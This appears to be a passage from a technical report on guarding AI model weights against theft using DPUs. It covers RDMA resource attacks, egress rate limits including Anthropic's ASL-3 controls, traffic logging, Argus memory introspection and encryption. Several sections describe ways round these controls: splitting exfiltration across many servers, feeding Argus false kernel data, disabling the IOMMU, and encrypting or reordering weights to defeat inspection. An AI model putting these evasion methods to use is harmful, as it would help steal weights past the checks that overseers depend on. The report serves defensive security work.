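| Kong and colleagues | Sent 1 Gb/s of traffic designed to exhaust the card | 50 Gb/s | 2 Gb/s |
| Kong and colleagues | Repeatedly deregistered memory regions and sent no data | 96.6 Gb/s | 48 Gb/s |
| Kong and colleagues | Sent one message at a time to a receiver with no buffer ready | 97.07 Gb/s | 0.018 Gb/s |
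| Kim and colleagues | Flooded the card with QPs, using under 5 Gb/s | 26.61 Gb/s | 1.64 Gb/s |
| *MTRDMA* | Sent 512-byte messages over 100 QPs | 91.5 Gb/s | 3.3 Gb/s |

In the first row, the card was supposed to guarantee the victim 50 Gb/s. The other attacks ran without a guarantee. Kong and colleagues also tested virtual functions, separate hardware queues and a software scheduler called Justitia, alone and in combination, but Husky defeated all of them. The third attack may no longer work on newer firmware, which Lou and colleagues report fixes an attack from the same group that also used the card's error handling.

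In the *MTRDMA* test, total traffic settled at about 38 Gb/s on a 100 Gb/s link, so bandwidth had not run out. The cause was fairly clearly the card's small cache. The attacker's QPs had pushed the victim's connection data out of it, and the card had to fetch that data again over PCIe for each packet.

Packet counts miss much of this because, as Lou and colleagues point out, cache misses cause extra PCIe traffic that doesn't show up on the Ethernet side. *Harmonic* therefore counts PCIe traffic at an FPGA-based switch between the card and the host, and attributes each memory access to a tenant by its address. It also weights operations by the resources they use, so an atomic operation (one that reads and changes a value in a single step) counts as much as three writes. In tests it withstood the Husky attacks that still worked, and each tenant received at least 80% of its guarantee. The prototype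 ran at only 25 Gb/s, though Lou and colleagues write that a large company is building the design into its next RDMA card.

Two later systems need no extra hardware beyond the card:

- *MTRDMA* limits how many QPs and memory regions each tenant can create. In the QP attack this cut the victim's loss from 94.5% to 0.08%. The checks run inside the tenant's own process, backed by caps in the host kernel, and its designers describe it as a way to contain resource use and not as a security boundary.
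- *White-Boxing RDMA with Packet-Granular Software Control* uses the DPA in a BlueField-3 to schedule RDMA packet by packet, and includes a scheduler that shares the card fairly between tenants. It does not limit the creation of QPs, according to *MTRDMA*.

Lou and colleagues leave out bare metal because a single tenant there has the card to itself. With a DPU, however, the tenant shares the card with the operator's storage and telemetry traffic. A tenant who exhausted the caches might slow the telemetry traffic that the operator uses to monitor the server.

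### A 1 TB model file

For theft of a model, the most useful property of a rate limit is that weights are large. A file of 1 TB contains 8 × 10¹² bits, and dividing by the rate gives the time to copy it:

| Outbound rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 800 Gb/s | 10 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mb/s | 22 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 9.3 days |

At 800 Gb/s, an attacker can steal the model weights before anyone can respond to an alarm, while at 10 Mb/s the transfer takes 9.3 days, which gives a security team time to stop it. An attacker can shorten either transfer by shrinking the file first. Reducing 16-bit weights to 4 bits would cut the 9.3 days to 2.3, with some loss of model quality.

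A tight limit is practical on the north-south port of a server that answers users in text. If 1,000 users each receive 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the text amounts to:

1,000 × 100 × 4 bytes × 8 = 3.2 Mb/s

Packet headers, formatting and encryption increase this several times over, but 100 Mb/s would still be ample. The limit would not affect loading a model onto the server, because that data is incoming. A service that produces video would need a much higher limit.

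Checkpoints are the main complication, because a training server saves copies of the model to storage through the same north-south card. At 10 Mb/s, one 1 TB checkpoint would take 9.3 days. The operator can use separate flow rules, with a high limit for the storage servers' addresses and a low one for everything else. The storage servers then need tight outbound limits too, or an attacker could save the weights there and collect them from another machine.

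No such limit is possible on the east-west ports. If two groups of servers each train a copy of the model and average their gradients after every step, each group sends about 1 TB per step, because there is one gradient for each weight, stored at the same precision. Even if 16 servers split this transfer, each has to send 62.5 GB, which takes just over a second at 400 Gb/s but over eight minutes at 1 Gb/s, so training would nearly stop. An alarm threshold couldn't separate theft from normal work either, because a single training step moves as much data as the theft would.

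### Outbound limits at Anthropic

Anthropic described a control of this kind in its May 2025 report on the safeguards for its ASL-3 standard, which covers models that could help someone cause serious harm. The company lists these "egress bandwidth controls" first among its new security measures. They limit the rate at which data can leave the secure computing environments that hold model weights. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits low enough that an attacker would struggle to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of its systems. Its security systems can also block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual.

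Anthropic describes the control as preliminary and more experimental than its other measures, many of which follow established practice. It reports that one benefit came from setting up the limit, which forced the company to find out how data flows out of its systems. It also sees the limits as preparation for possibly moving weights to networks with no outside connection.

The report does not give the rates or name the device that enforces them. It describes the limit as applying at the boundary of an environment, which may contain many servers. That fits the 1 TB example, where tight limits are workable for traffic leaving the cluster but not for traffic between GPUs. A DPU on each north-south port could enforce part of such a limit, but so could a gateway that all outbound traffic must cross.

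### Splitting a transfer

A limit on each card protects a model poorly if the attacker controls many servers. With *N* servers that can each send at rate *r*, a file of size *S* takes *S* ÷ (*N* × *r*). At 10 Mb/s per card, 1,000 servers could send 1 TB in:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (1,000 × 10⁷ bits/s) = 800 seconds

The transfer now takes 13 minutes instead of 9.3 days, and no card has exceeded its limit. The attacker can spread the file across the servers over the unrestricted east-west network, or over NVLink within a rack. To get back to 9.3 days through per-card limits alone, the operator would have to cut each card's limit to 10 Kb/s, which is too slow for almost any service.

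The operator therefore needs a limit on total outbound traffic. A gateway can enforce that limit directly if all outbound traffic passes through it. If DPUs enforce it instead, a central controller has to add up their outbound counts and divide a shared allowance among them. Wang and colleagues note that cloud providers already centrally assign rates to pairs of virtual machines and enforce them at each end. The controller that Chen and colleagues built for JANUS distributes rules in a similar way but doesn't keep totals.

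The controller can keep the total exact without approving every packet by handing out the allowance in small portions. If each of 1,000 DPUs may hold 10 MB of unused allowance, the fleet can send at most 10 GB, or 1% of the model, after the controller stops issuing more. Smaller portions lower this maximum but require more messages over the out-of-band network.

Splitting the transfer over time is harder to stop. A token bucket doesn't track long-term totals, so an attacker who stays under the limit can continue indefinitely. A total per day or month helps only if the theft stands out from normal use. If a cluster normally sends 500 GB a day, an attacker who adds 1% needs 200 days to send 1 TB, and ordinary variation in demand would probably hide the increase. The same 5 GB a day is much easier to spot in per-destination totals, especially if it all goes to an address the cluster has never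 contacted.

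## Logging traffic and watching the host from the DPU

An operator needs weeks or months of records to spot a slow theft in per-destination totals, and so has to decide in advance how much detail to keep. The table lists the options for one port that sends 400 Gb/s all day in 4,096-byte packets.

| Record | What produces it | Volume per day | What it can answer later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters, every second | The port and the embedded switch | 0.7 GB | How much data left, and when |
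| Flow records, every 30 seconds | The virtual switch on the Arm cores | 1.4 GB | Which machines exchanged it |
| Headers of 1 packet in 10,000 | The embedded switch and the Arm cores | 6.7 GB | Roughly which connections and operations carried it |
| Headers of every packet | The embedded switch, plus a program that trims the copies | 67 TB | Every operation, in order |
| Whole packets | The embedded switch | 4.3 PB | What the data was, unless the sender encrypted it |

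The first row assumes 1,000 counters of 8 bytes each, and the second assumes 10,000 flows with 50 bytes per record.

### Counters and the telemetry service

The DOCA Telemetry Service collects the card's counters and sends them to monitoring systems. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Telemetry Service Guide*, it comes with the standard BlueField software, starts at boot and takes a reading every second by default. It does not save the readings to disk by default, so an operator who never sets up an export has no history to search after an incident.

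The DOCA Telemetry Service also runs on a BlueField-3 locked in zero-trust mode, and NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with DOCA Telemetry Service(DTS) and Blueman* (2025) describes how to set it up there with a web dashboard. Administrators can install a version on the host too, where it can also collect GPU readings, but an attacker with root on the host could falsify those readings.

Besides traffic totals, the service can report how many RDMA reads, writes and atomic operations arrived, and how many requests failed with an access error. A burst of access errors could mean someone is guessing rkeys. But NVIDIA notes that the card keeps most of these counts per function (each interface it presents) and shows them only on that function. The counts for a tenant's traffic may therefore be visible only to the tenant's own driver. An operator can test this by sending a request with a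 wrong rkey and checking whether any count rises on the Arm side.

A one-second reading is also coarse at this speed, because the port can send 50 GB between two readings. The total will be right, but it won't show whether the data left in one burst or went to one destination.

### Flow records

A flow record lists one flow's addresses, ports, start and end times, and packet and byte counts. The virtual switch on the Arm cores can build these records from the counters of its flow rules, so the cores don't have to examine each packet.

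Ordinary flow records may show several RDMA connections between two servers as one flow, because all RoCEv2 traffic uses the same destination port and the records have no field for the QP number. To get a record for each QP, the operator needs either a flow rule that matches each destination QP number or a program on the DPA that reads the BTH. Either method has to track connections as programs open and close them.

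*InfiniBand Network Monitoring* (Hintze, 2021), from the Air Force Institute of Technology, reports an early test of flow records on a DPU. Hintze connected two servers with first-generation BlueField cards over a 100 Gb/s link and sent traffic at up to 25 Gb/s. The table gives the share of packets each tool missed. Wireshark, its command-line version tshark, and tcpdump capture packets, while ntopng received flow records from the virtual switch on the card.

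| Tool | 1 Gb/s | 5 Gb/s | 25 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireshark on the host | 3.1% | 54.9% | 90.0% |
| tcpdump on the host | 7.4% | 43.6% | 70.8% |
| tshark on the BlueField | 65.7% | 98.2% | Not tested |
| tcpdump on the BlueField | 98.6% | 98.2% | Not tested |
| ntopng with flow records | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% |

With hardware offload on, the two capture tools on the BlueField caught only the first packet of the TCP traffic, because the embedded switch handled the rest. Hintze had to turn offload off so that every packet went through the Arm cores. The flow records worked with offload on or off.

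Despite the thesis's title, the test traffic was TCP over Ethernet, which the host's kernel handles. The losses therefore measure how quickly capture tools become overloaded, not whether they can capture RDMA traffic. For evidence on RDMA, Hintze relies on an earlier thesis, which found that standard tools could not capture packets that programs sent through the RDMA interface. The ntopng result is not directly comparable with the others, since a flow record can count a packet without keeping any of it. ntopng also ran on the server's host, where an attacker with root could have altered its records.

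A BlueField-3 has four times the bandwidth of Hintze's link, and its DPA can inspect packets without using the Arm cores, but capturing all traffic on the Arm cores has become harder. Hintze's 1 Gb/s tests sent about 87,000 packets a second, while a fully loaded 400 Gb/s port carries 140 times as many, even with much larger packets. Newer Arm cores are probably not fast enough to make up the difference, because Schrötter and colleagues got only about 100,000 packets a second through one Arm core on a BlueField-3.

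### Sampled packets

With sampling, the card copies one packet in every *N* and sends its header to a collector. Unlike a flow record, a sampled RoCEv2 header includes the QP number and the opcode. If the card picks packets at random, the chance that it misses all *n* packets of a transfer is:

(1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ

For *N* = 10,000 and packets of 4,096 bytes, this gives:

| Size of transfer | Packets | Chance of missing it |
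|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 244 | 98% |
| 10 MB | 2,441 | 78% |
| 100 MB | 24,414 | 9% |
| 1 GB | 244,141 | 1 in 40 billion |

Sampling at this rate is therefore enough to notice the theft of a large model but would usually miss a stolen password or encryption key. A 1 TB transfer would produce about 24,000 samples, enough to estimate its size to within about 1%. Splitting the transfer into small pieces doesn't change the number of samples, though it makes them harder to link to each other.

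Samples are worse at showing which memory an attacker read. Only a read's request packet contains the memory address, and the card has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sampling that packet. Most samples would come from the response packets, which identify the two servers and include a QP number but not the address.

Sampling can also disturb the traffic. sFlow is a common sampling protocol, and Open vSwitch supports it. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* warns that when sFlow and hardware offload are both on, the card may briefly forward sampled TCP traffic out of order, and suggests turning one of them off. NVIDIA mentions only TCP, but reordering usually affects RDMA more than TCP, so an operator should test sampling on RDMA traffic before deploying it.

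### Mirrored headers and full capture

Mirroring copies every packet that matches a rule. To save space, a program can keep only the start of each copy. For one full port, the arithmetic is:

400 × 10⁹ bits/s ÷ (4,096 × 8 bits) = 12.2 million packets a second

12.2 million × 64 bytes = 780 MB a second

780 MB × 86,400 seconds = 67 TB a day

This covers only one direction. Packets with payloads of 1,024 bytes would quadruple the volume, because each packet carries its own headers.

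Keeping 64 bytes is also slightly too little for RDMA. The Ethernet, IPv4, UDP and BTH headers take up 54 bytes, and the RETH, which describes the memory request, takes another 16. Cutting at 64 bytes keeps the memory address but loses half of the rkey and the whole length field. Keeping 70 bytes captures the whole RETH and raises the volume to 74 TB a day.

A DPU cannot store such a log for long. At over 6 Gb/s, the headers would fill the 128 GB of storage on the BlueField-3 in *SkimROOT* in under three minutes. The out-of-band port is too slow to export them, since on a BlueField-3 it shares a single 1 Gb/s link with the BMC, according to NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026). The card would have to send the headers over its main ports, alongside the traffic they describe.

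Full copies of the traffic are far larger, at 50 GB a second. Sending them out through the same port would halve the bandwidth left for normal traffic. Hintze wanted to mirror traffic to a separate port for monitoring, but throughput never exceeded 5 Gb/s with mirroring enabled in Open vSwitch. Today the embedded switch can make the copies in hardware, which should avoid most of that slowdown, but the copies still have to be sent somewhere.

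Full capture is much more practical on a port with a strict outbound limit. At 100 Mb/s, the limit suggested earlier for a server that answers in text, all outgoing packets add up to:

12.5 MB/s × 86,400 s = 1.08 TB a day

The out-of-band port could carry that using 10% of its capacity. An operator could therefore keep every packet that leaves the cluster for a few weeks, and rely on counters and samples for traffic between GPUs. Many of those packets will be encrypted, but their sizes, times and destinations are still useful.

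### The traffic sniffer on a restricted host

NVIDIA's offloaded traffic sniffer lets tcpdump capture RDMA packets on the host, but it is unclear whether it still works in zero-trust mode. NVIDIA's instructions for the sniffer do not mention restricted hosts, but none of the four restrictions in `mlxprivhost` mentions packet capture, so the host may still be able to capture its own traffic. The tracer that zero-trust mode disables is a different tool. Compatibility is also a problem because the sniffer instructions are for the MLNX_OFED driver, which NVIDIA says does not support BlueField-3.

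A tenant with root on the host could stop a sniffer running there or edit its output, so the operator should capture traffic on the DPU's Arm cores. This requires a rule that mirrors the host's traffic to those cores, because packets on the fast path otherwise never reach them.

### Reading the host's memory with Argus

Packet logs identify machines and connections, but not the programs behind them. DOCA Argus, an NVIDIA service that runs on the Arm cores, tries to fill that gap by reading the host's memory, a technique called memory introspection. Drawing on NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* and on how Linux organises its memory, the process is roughly as follows:

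1. Argus loads a profile of the host's kernel. The profile contains a map of the host's memory and the kernel's debug symbols, which give the location and layout of its data structures. Argus should find a suitable profile automatically. If an administrator has to make one by hand, it needs renewing after each kernel update.
2. The DPU reads selected parts of the host's memory over PCIe, without using the host's processors.
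3. Argus converts the kernel's virtual addresses into physical ones by following the host's page tables. This is probably why an earlier version worked only with four-level page tables, a limit that NVIDIA listed at the time.
4. From the kernel's records of running processes, Argus extracts each one's name, user, parent, command line and open files. Linux treats a network socket as an open file, so this also leads to the process's TCP connections, with their addresses, ports and byte counts.
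5. A policy engine discards what is irrelevant and reports the rest as events or, if it looks like an attack, as alerts.

If a flow record shows that server A sent 40 GB over TCP to an unfamiliar address, Argus can match the addresses and ports to a process and report its container, its parent process and the SHA-256 hash of its program file. It can also raise an alert if that program was not part of the container's original image, or if a remote connection was feeding commands to a shell.

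Argus offers much less for RDMA. Its connection records and its alert for connections that transfer too much data cover only TCP, so a process could send a whole model by RDMA without triggering that alert. Argus could still provide indirect evidence. An RDMA program on Linux normally opens a device file and loads RDMA libraries, both of which Argus can list, and many programs first exchange QP numbers over TCP. An investigator could use this evidence to narrow the search to a few processes, but could not match a particular QP to one of them from Argus's records alone.

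Argus also takes snapshots. It waits for a set time between scans, so it can miss a process that starts and finishes in between.

### How an attacker could blind Argus

NVIDIA claims that Argus has no overhead, does not depend on the host's resources and stays invisible to attackers even on a compromised system. Its guide gives no measurements or detection rates to support these claims. Argus must have some overhead because its reads use PCIe and memory bandwidth, though it may be too small to notice.

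The independence claim is weaker still. Most servers have an IOMMU, hardware that can restrict which parts of memory a device may access. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* requires a bare-metal host to turn the IOMMU off or set it to "passthrough", which lets devices access memory without those restrictions. The host's kernel reads this setting at boot, so a tenant with root could change it and restart the server, after which the DPU's reads should fail. The tenant might even have a good reason to do this, because passthrough also exposes the server's memory to any faulty or malicious device.

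An operator would probably notice if Argus stopped working, because it reports when it fails to start, recognise the operating system or collect data. The operator could cut off a server whose reports stop. But this makes Argus a condition of service that depends on the tenant's cooperation, since the operator can't impose it on an unwilling host.

An attacker who controls the kernel can also leave Argus running and feed it false data, for example by removing a malicious process from the list that Argus reads. Argus has an alert for hidden processes, but NVIDIA's guide does not explain how it works. Such tools usually compare two structures that should agree, such as the list of processes and the table of process numbers. This catches an attacker who changes only one of them, but an attacker could change both, or leave a harmless copy of the kernel's data where Argus looks while the kernel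 uses a different one. The DPU would have difficulty detecting the switch, because it can read the host's memory but not the processor registers that determine which page tables are in use.

Argus also has adjustable limits on how many processes, threads and open files it tracks. An attacker could start thousands of dummy processes and hope that the malicious one falls outside the limit, but Argus reports when it reaches a limit.

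NVIDIA's confidential-computing software conflicts with Argus, another NVIDIA product. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the software list support for AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, which encrypt a virtual machine's private memory and keep the operator's software and ordinary devices out of it. A DPU should therefore be unable to read the kernel structures inside such a machine, so the operator could not use Argus to inspect memory that the customer has closed to it.

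Argus probably cannot see GPU memory either. NVIDIA states that Argus extracts information only from kernel structures, and presents this as a privacy protection for users. Since July 2026, NVIDIA has listed "key GPU metrics" among the data Argus can gather without an agent on the host. These metrics could include temperature or utilisation, and NVIDIA does not claim that Argus reads the contents of GPU memory. With GPUDirect RDMA, model weights can move between servers without passing through any memory that Argus examines.

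Argus now supports more types of server, but its documentation has lagged behind. In the DOCA 3.2 release notes, NVIDIA announced support for two more hypervisors and a beta version for Grace, the Arm-based processor in GB200 and GB300 trays. The Argus guide for the same release still listed only x86 processors and one tested hypervisor. A later release extended Argus's Arm support.

Zero-trust mode does not prevent Argus from monitoring the host, because it restricts the host's access to the card, not the card's access to the host. NVIDIA's 2026 deployment guide shows Argus running on two locked BlueField-3 cards, but a running service may still fail to detect anything. A more useful test would be for an operator to install a known rootkit on a spare server, use it to hide a process, and check whether Argus raises the alert.

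### Protecting the logs

On a locked DPU, an attacker with root on the host cannot log in to the Arm side and delete records there, but may still be able to cause Argus to discard them. Argus keeps a limited number of local log files and deletes the oldest, so a program that constantly starts and stops processes could replace useful records with useless ones. The operator should send records to another machine as soon as the DPU creates them.

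Both services can export through Fluent Bit, an open-source program that forwards logs, and the out-of-band port keeps that traffic away from the host. In NVIDIA's example for Argus, Fluent Bit accepts records over plain TCP on all of the DPU's network addresses, so anyone who can reach that TCP port might insert false records. If Fluent Bit runs on the DPU, it can listen only on the local address instead.

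Keeping the host out does not protect the logs from a dishonest administrator or from someone who breaks into the DPU. For that, the logs have to be tamper-evident, meaning that any later change is detectable. The Argus guide does not describe a way to do this, so the operator has to add one. A common method is a hash chain, which gives each record a short fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

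*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ record ᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone edits record 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match.

An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute the chain from record 500 onwards. To make this detectable, the DPU should regularly send its latest fingerprint to a separate system that the intruder cannot alter. Sending one 32-byte fingerprint a second adds up to only 2.8 MB a day and limits undetected rewriting to the last second of records. The separate system should also raise an alarm when fingerprints stop arriving, because the intruder may leave a gap in the log instead of forging an entry. A hash chain cannot detect a record that was false from the start, such as one written by a DPU that the intruder already controls.

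Timestamps can be wrong even in an intact log. Argus copies process start times and file modification times from the host, where an attacker with root can change the clock. Each message also has a timestamp for the event itself. If the DPU sets that timestamp from its own clock, as seems likely, investigators should use it to order events.

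## Reading payloads, and what encryption hides

Counters, flow records and headers describe a transfer but don't show its contents. To learn whether 40 GB of outgoing data is a model or a batch of videos, an operator needs deep packet inspection, which means examining the payload. A DPU can do this only if it can process the payload fast enough, has the data unencrypted, and can tell from the bytes what they represent. RDMA traffic between GPUs rarely meets all three conditions. An AI agent's text requests to a model can meet them, and NVIDIA introduced a product for inspecting such requests in October 2026.

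### Packet rates on the Arm cores

*Packet Filtering with VPP on BlueField-3 Arm Cores and 100G NICs* (Haryachyy, 2026) tested VPP, an open-source packet-processing program, on the Arm cores of a BlueField-3 in DPU mode. A second machine flooded the card with packets, which VPP received through DPDK, compared with an access control list and dropped. The follow-up, *Faster Packet Filtering on BlueField-3 Arm Cores with VPP's Native RDMA Driver* (Haryachyy, 2026), replaced DPDK with a driver that passes packets from the card to VPP with less work in between. "RDMA" in the driver's name refers to the programming interface it uses, and the test traffic was still an ordinary packet flood.

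| Packet size | With DPDK | With VPP's own driver |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 58.7 million a second | 86.0 million a second |
| 128 bytes | 52 million a second | Full speed of a 100 Gb/s port |
| 256 bytes | Full speed | Full speed |

The 128-byte DPDK figure comes from the first test, which used older software. On an ordinary server, VPP dropped about 140 million packets a second, according to Haryachyy's *Tuning a VPP Data Plane to 100GbE Line Rate*. Most of the processor time went to moving packets through VPP rather than matching rules.

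With VPP's own driver, each of the 12 worker threads handled about 7 million packets a second, about 70 times the rate Schrötter and colleagues achieved on one Arm core. The difference probably comes from the software, because VPP takes packets straight from the card's queues and skips the kernel's network code.

An older experiment, described in *Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption* (Diamond, 2022), supports the same conclusion. With a first-generation BlueField placed between two servers, the capture program tcpdump missed most of the packets, while a DPDK program that only forwarded them lost almost none and carried up to about 70 Gb/s of RoCEv2 traffic. *Performance Characteristics of the BlueField-2 SmartNIC* (Liu, Maltzahn and colleagues, 2021) reports that the BlueField-2's Arm cores could fill only about 60% of a 100 Gb/s link when they sent packets through the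 kernel.

The Arm cores of a BlueField-3 could therefore probably check every header on a full 400 Gb/s port, which carries 12.2 million 4,096-byte packets a second, although earlier results with capture tools had made this look unlikely. Some doubt remains because Haryachyy's test used 100 Gb/s ports and VPP dropped the packets instead of forwarding them. The filter also never read payloads, so the test did not measure how fast the cores can inspect them.

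### The cost of reading every byte

Larger packets mean fewer headers, but the number of bytes to read stays the same. If all 16 Arm cores worked on a 400 Gb/s stream at 2.13 GHz, the time for each packet would be:

16 × 2.13 × 10⁹ cycles/s ÷ (12.2 × 10⁶ packets/s) ≈ 2,800 cycles

VPP's header filter used about 300 cycles per packet in the faster test. That leaves 2,500 cycles for 4,096 bytes, or roughly 0.6 cycles per byte. A core can compare several bytes at once, so a search for one fixed pattern might fit within that limit. Decrypting the data or running a classifier on it would take far longer.

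Diamond measured how encryption affects throughput on the Arm cores of a BlueField-2. A test program reached just under 10 Gb/s with the AES cipher and over 40 Gb/s with a dummy cipher that left the data unchanged, so AES caused most of the slowdown.

Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField* gives newer figures for BlueField-3. Tetrate sells products based on Envoy, an open-source proxy, and tested it with TLS, the encryption that websites use. One Arm core carried 6.6 Gb/s with encryption in software and 13.6 Gb/s with the card's encryption hardware. Even if the higher figure scaled perfectly to 16 cores, the total would be 218 Gb/s, little more than half of the port's capacity. The test network limited the actual 16-core test to 77 Gb/s.

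Tetrate's test was also easier than real inspection, because Envoy sent back fixed responses and did not have to decrypt data from one server and re-encrypt it for another. When Tetrate added a firewall that reads the body of each request, the encryption hardware improved throughput by only 11%, because the firewall still ran on the Arm cores.

Inspecting only part of the traffic can save processor time. NVIDIA describes running Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection program, on the Arm cores of a BlueField-3. Once Suricata marks a flow for bypass, a hardware rule sends the rest of it directly between the host and the network at full speed. However, an attacker who knows this can begin a flow with harmless data and send the model weights after the bypass starts.

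### RoCE BALBOA

Heer and colleagues avoid the slow processors by building inspection into the RDMA hardware. BALBOA, their open-source RoCEv2 design, runs on an FPGA card and can exchange data with commercial ConnectX cards through ordinary switches. It processes 64 bytes in each clock cycle:

64 bytes × 8 × 250 million cycles/s = 128 Gb/s

In tests, BALBOA filled a 100 Gb/s link for both reads and writes. Heer and colleagues expect newer FPGA cards to allow 200 Gb/s.

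BALBOA inspects incoming packets as follows:

1. The card sends a copy of each packet to the inspection module while the normal RDMA logic processes the original.
2. A small neural network, which the designers converted into a circuit, classifies the payload 64 bytes at a time. Each result takes 44 nanoseconds.
3. The module combines these results into a decision and passes it to the logic that handles the BTH.
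4. The card either drops a suspicious packet or delivers it with a warning, which can prompt the host's operating system to run further checks.

The inspection finishes before the normal processing does, so it did not reduce throughput or add latency in the tests. If the host is untrusted, only dropping packets is useful, because a compromised operating system could ignore a warning.

Heer and colleagues trained the network to tell compiled malware from common kinds of data, such as tables, images and plain text. It detected 97.83% of the executables that filled the payload and 89.35% of those that made up part of it. They describe the false-positive rate as low, but it would need to be very low at 100 Gb/s. A link at that speed carries about 3 million full-size packets a second, so a rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 300 packets a second.

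These results are good evidence that an RDMA card can run a simple classifier on every byte, but weak evidence that it could catch a stolen model. Malware contains machine code, which has a recognisable structure, and the classifier was not trained on weights or gradients. An attacker could also compress or encrypt a file to remove the patterns it had learned to detect.

An operator can't add this module to a BlueField or ConnectX card, because the RDMA logic in those cards is fixed. The operator would have to replace the network cards with FPGAs, which run at 100 Gb/s, a quarter of the speed of a ConnectX-7 in a Hopper server.

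### Who holds the encryption keys

RoCEv2 has no encryption of its own, so both headers and payloads cross the network in readable form, as Heer and colleagues point out. Operators can add encryption at several points. What the DPU can read depends on whether the data reaches it before or after that step. For data leaving server A through its DPU, the possibilities are:

| Where encryption happens | What A's DPU can read | What a tap on the cable after the DPU can read |
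|---|---|---|
| A program on A's host or GPU | RDMA headers, sizes and timing | The same |
| A's DPU | Everything | Outer addresses, sizes and timing |
| The first switch | Everything | Everything, until the data reaches the switch |
| Server B, after the data arrives | Everything | Everything |

IPsec and MACsec are the two common standards for encryption on the DPU. IPsec encrypts IP packets between two endpoints and usually leaves the outer IP addresses readable so that routers can deliver the packets. MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames, one layer lower, so it hides the IP addresses too. It normally protects a single link, so a switch at the other end decrypts the frame before forwarding it.

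Diamond tested IPsec on a BlueField-2 with a 100 Gb/s link. RoCEv2 traffic reached nearly 86 Gb/s when the card's hardware did the encryption, only slightly less than without encryption. Ordinary Ethernet traffic stayed below 5 Gb/s because the configuration sent it through the kernel on the Arm cores first. IPsec cannot protect native InfiniBand, which has no IP addresses.

An independent figure for BlueField-3 is harder to find. NVIDIA lists faster IPsec and new MACsec hardware among the card's improvements. But when Heer and colleagues tried to compare its encryption with BALBOA's, they could not build the modified IPsec software that NVIDIA's documentation calls for. They also found no documented way to encrypt individual RDMA flows on the card. An operator should allow time to get the encryption working, though these problems don't show that the hardware is slow.

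Inavolu and Hasan demonstrated MACsec for RDMA on a different DPU, Marvell's OCTEON. A program on the host posts its RDMA request as usual, but to a stand-in queue pair. The DPU copies the data over PCIe into a buffer in its own memory, and software on the DPU builds the RoCEv2 packets using a second, real queue pair. A hardware block then encrypts each packet just before it leaves the port.

This design gives the DPU a complete, readable copy of the data in memory, where an inspection program could examine it, but it requires an extra copy and a software implementation of RDMA. The presentation describes the encryption as running at line rate but gives no throughput measurements for the whole path, so the design's performance with GPU traffic is unclear.

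Reading unencrypted data is less direct on a BlueField, because an operator has to divert packets from the fast path before the hardware encrypts them. If the ConnectX-9 cards in a Vera Rubin server encrypt east-west traffic, they contain the plaintext but cannot run a program to inspect it.

IPsec encryption on the DPU hides the RDMA opcode, QP number and memory address from switch-based filters such as Bedrock. JANUS can still read the RDMA header on the sending DPU before encryption and on the receiving DPU after decryption.

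**Encryption on the host or GPU.** If a program encrypts its data before handing it to the network card, the DPU has no key and cannot read the payload. It can still read the RDMA headers, because the card needs them to deliver the data. Encrypting on the host or GPU is the natural choice for a tenant who does not trust the cloud provider.

An attacker who controls the host can easily encrypt a model file with a key the operator has never had, then send it over any permitted connection. The operator could ban encrypted payloads, but would need a reliable way to recognise them. Well-encrypted data looks random, but so do compressed files, and weights packed into 4-bit numbers may look close to random as well.

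**Encryption further along the route.** A switch may encrypt traffic before it leaves the building, or a storage server may encrypt a checkpoint before writing it to disk. Neither affects what server A's DPU can read as the data leaves A. When A later reads the checkpoint back, its DPU receives readable data if the storage server decrypts the checkpoint, but only ciphertext if A's host does.

The type of encryption matters as well as where it happens. BALBOA's AES module adds only 44 nanoseconds and keeps up with the full 100 Gb/s, but it uses counter mode, which hides data without protecting it from changes. An attacker on the network can change any bit of the decrypted data by flipping the same bit of the ciphertext. Diamond's IPsec set-up also authenticated each packet, so the receiver would reject an altered one.

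The order of the modules also matters. In BALBOA's published layout, the inspection module examines packets as they arrive from the network, and decryption happens later, on the host side of the RDMA logic. With both in use, the inspection module would apparently receive ciphertext. Heer and colleagues note that designers can move the encryption module, which would solve this, but they tested the two functions separately.

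### Why a tensor has no label

A DPU may be unable to tell what data is even when the data is unencrypted and the DPU has enough time to read it. GPU programs store weights, gradients and caches as tensors, which are large arrays of numbers. When one server writes a tensor into another's memory, the RDMA headers contain an address, a length and an rkey, and the payload contains only the numbers.

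The label is missing because the receiving program doesn't need it. Both servers run parts of the same job, and the program on server B already has a record that the next block to arrive in a certain buffer will be, say, the gradients for layer 12, along with their name, shape and number format. Programs also reuse buffers, so an address that held gradients a moment ago may now hold something else.

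On a typical server, the four bytes `0A D7 23 3C` represent 0.01 if the program uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. If it uses the 16-bit format bfloat16, they represent two numbers, about −150 trillion and 0.00995. An inspector could reject the second reading because no sensible model contains such a large value. With enough data, it could probably work out the format this way. But it couldn't tell from the value 0.01 alone whether the number was a weight, a gradient or a cache entry, because 0.01 is ordinary for all three.

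Statistics might help a little in telling weights from gradients. Gradients change at every training step, while the weights of a finished model stay the same, so two transfers with identical contents are more likely to be weights. A classifier trained on a particular model might also learn how that model's weights are distributed. An attacker could defeat either method by multiplying all the numbers by a constant or changing their order, then reversing the change later.

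An operator who has a copy of the weights could search for exact matches instead. The DPU would store a short fingerprint of each 4,096-byte block and compare it with passing payloads. For a 1 TB model with fingerprints of 8 bytes, the list would take up:

10¹² ÷ 4,096 × 8 bytes ≈ 2 GB

This would fit in the memory of a BlueField-3, but the match has to be exact. If the attacker inserts one byte at the start of the file, every block boundary shifts and none of the fingerprints match. Techniques that handle shifted data take more computation per byte, and they also fail once the attacker encrypts the file. On the east-west network, the search would also raise constant false alarms, because servers legitimately send each other weights.

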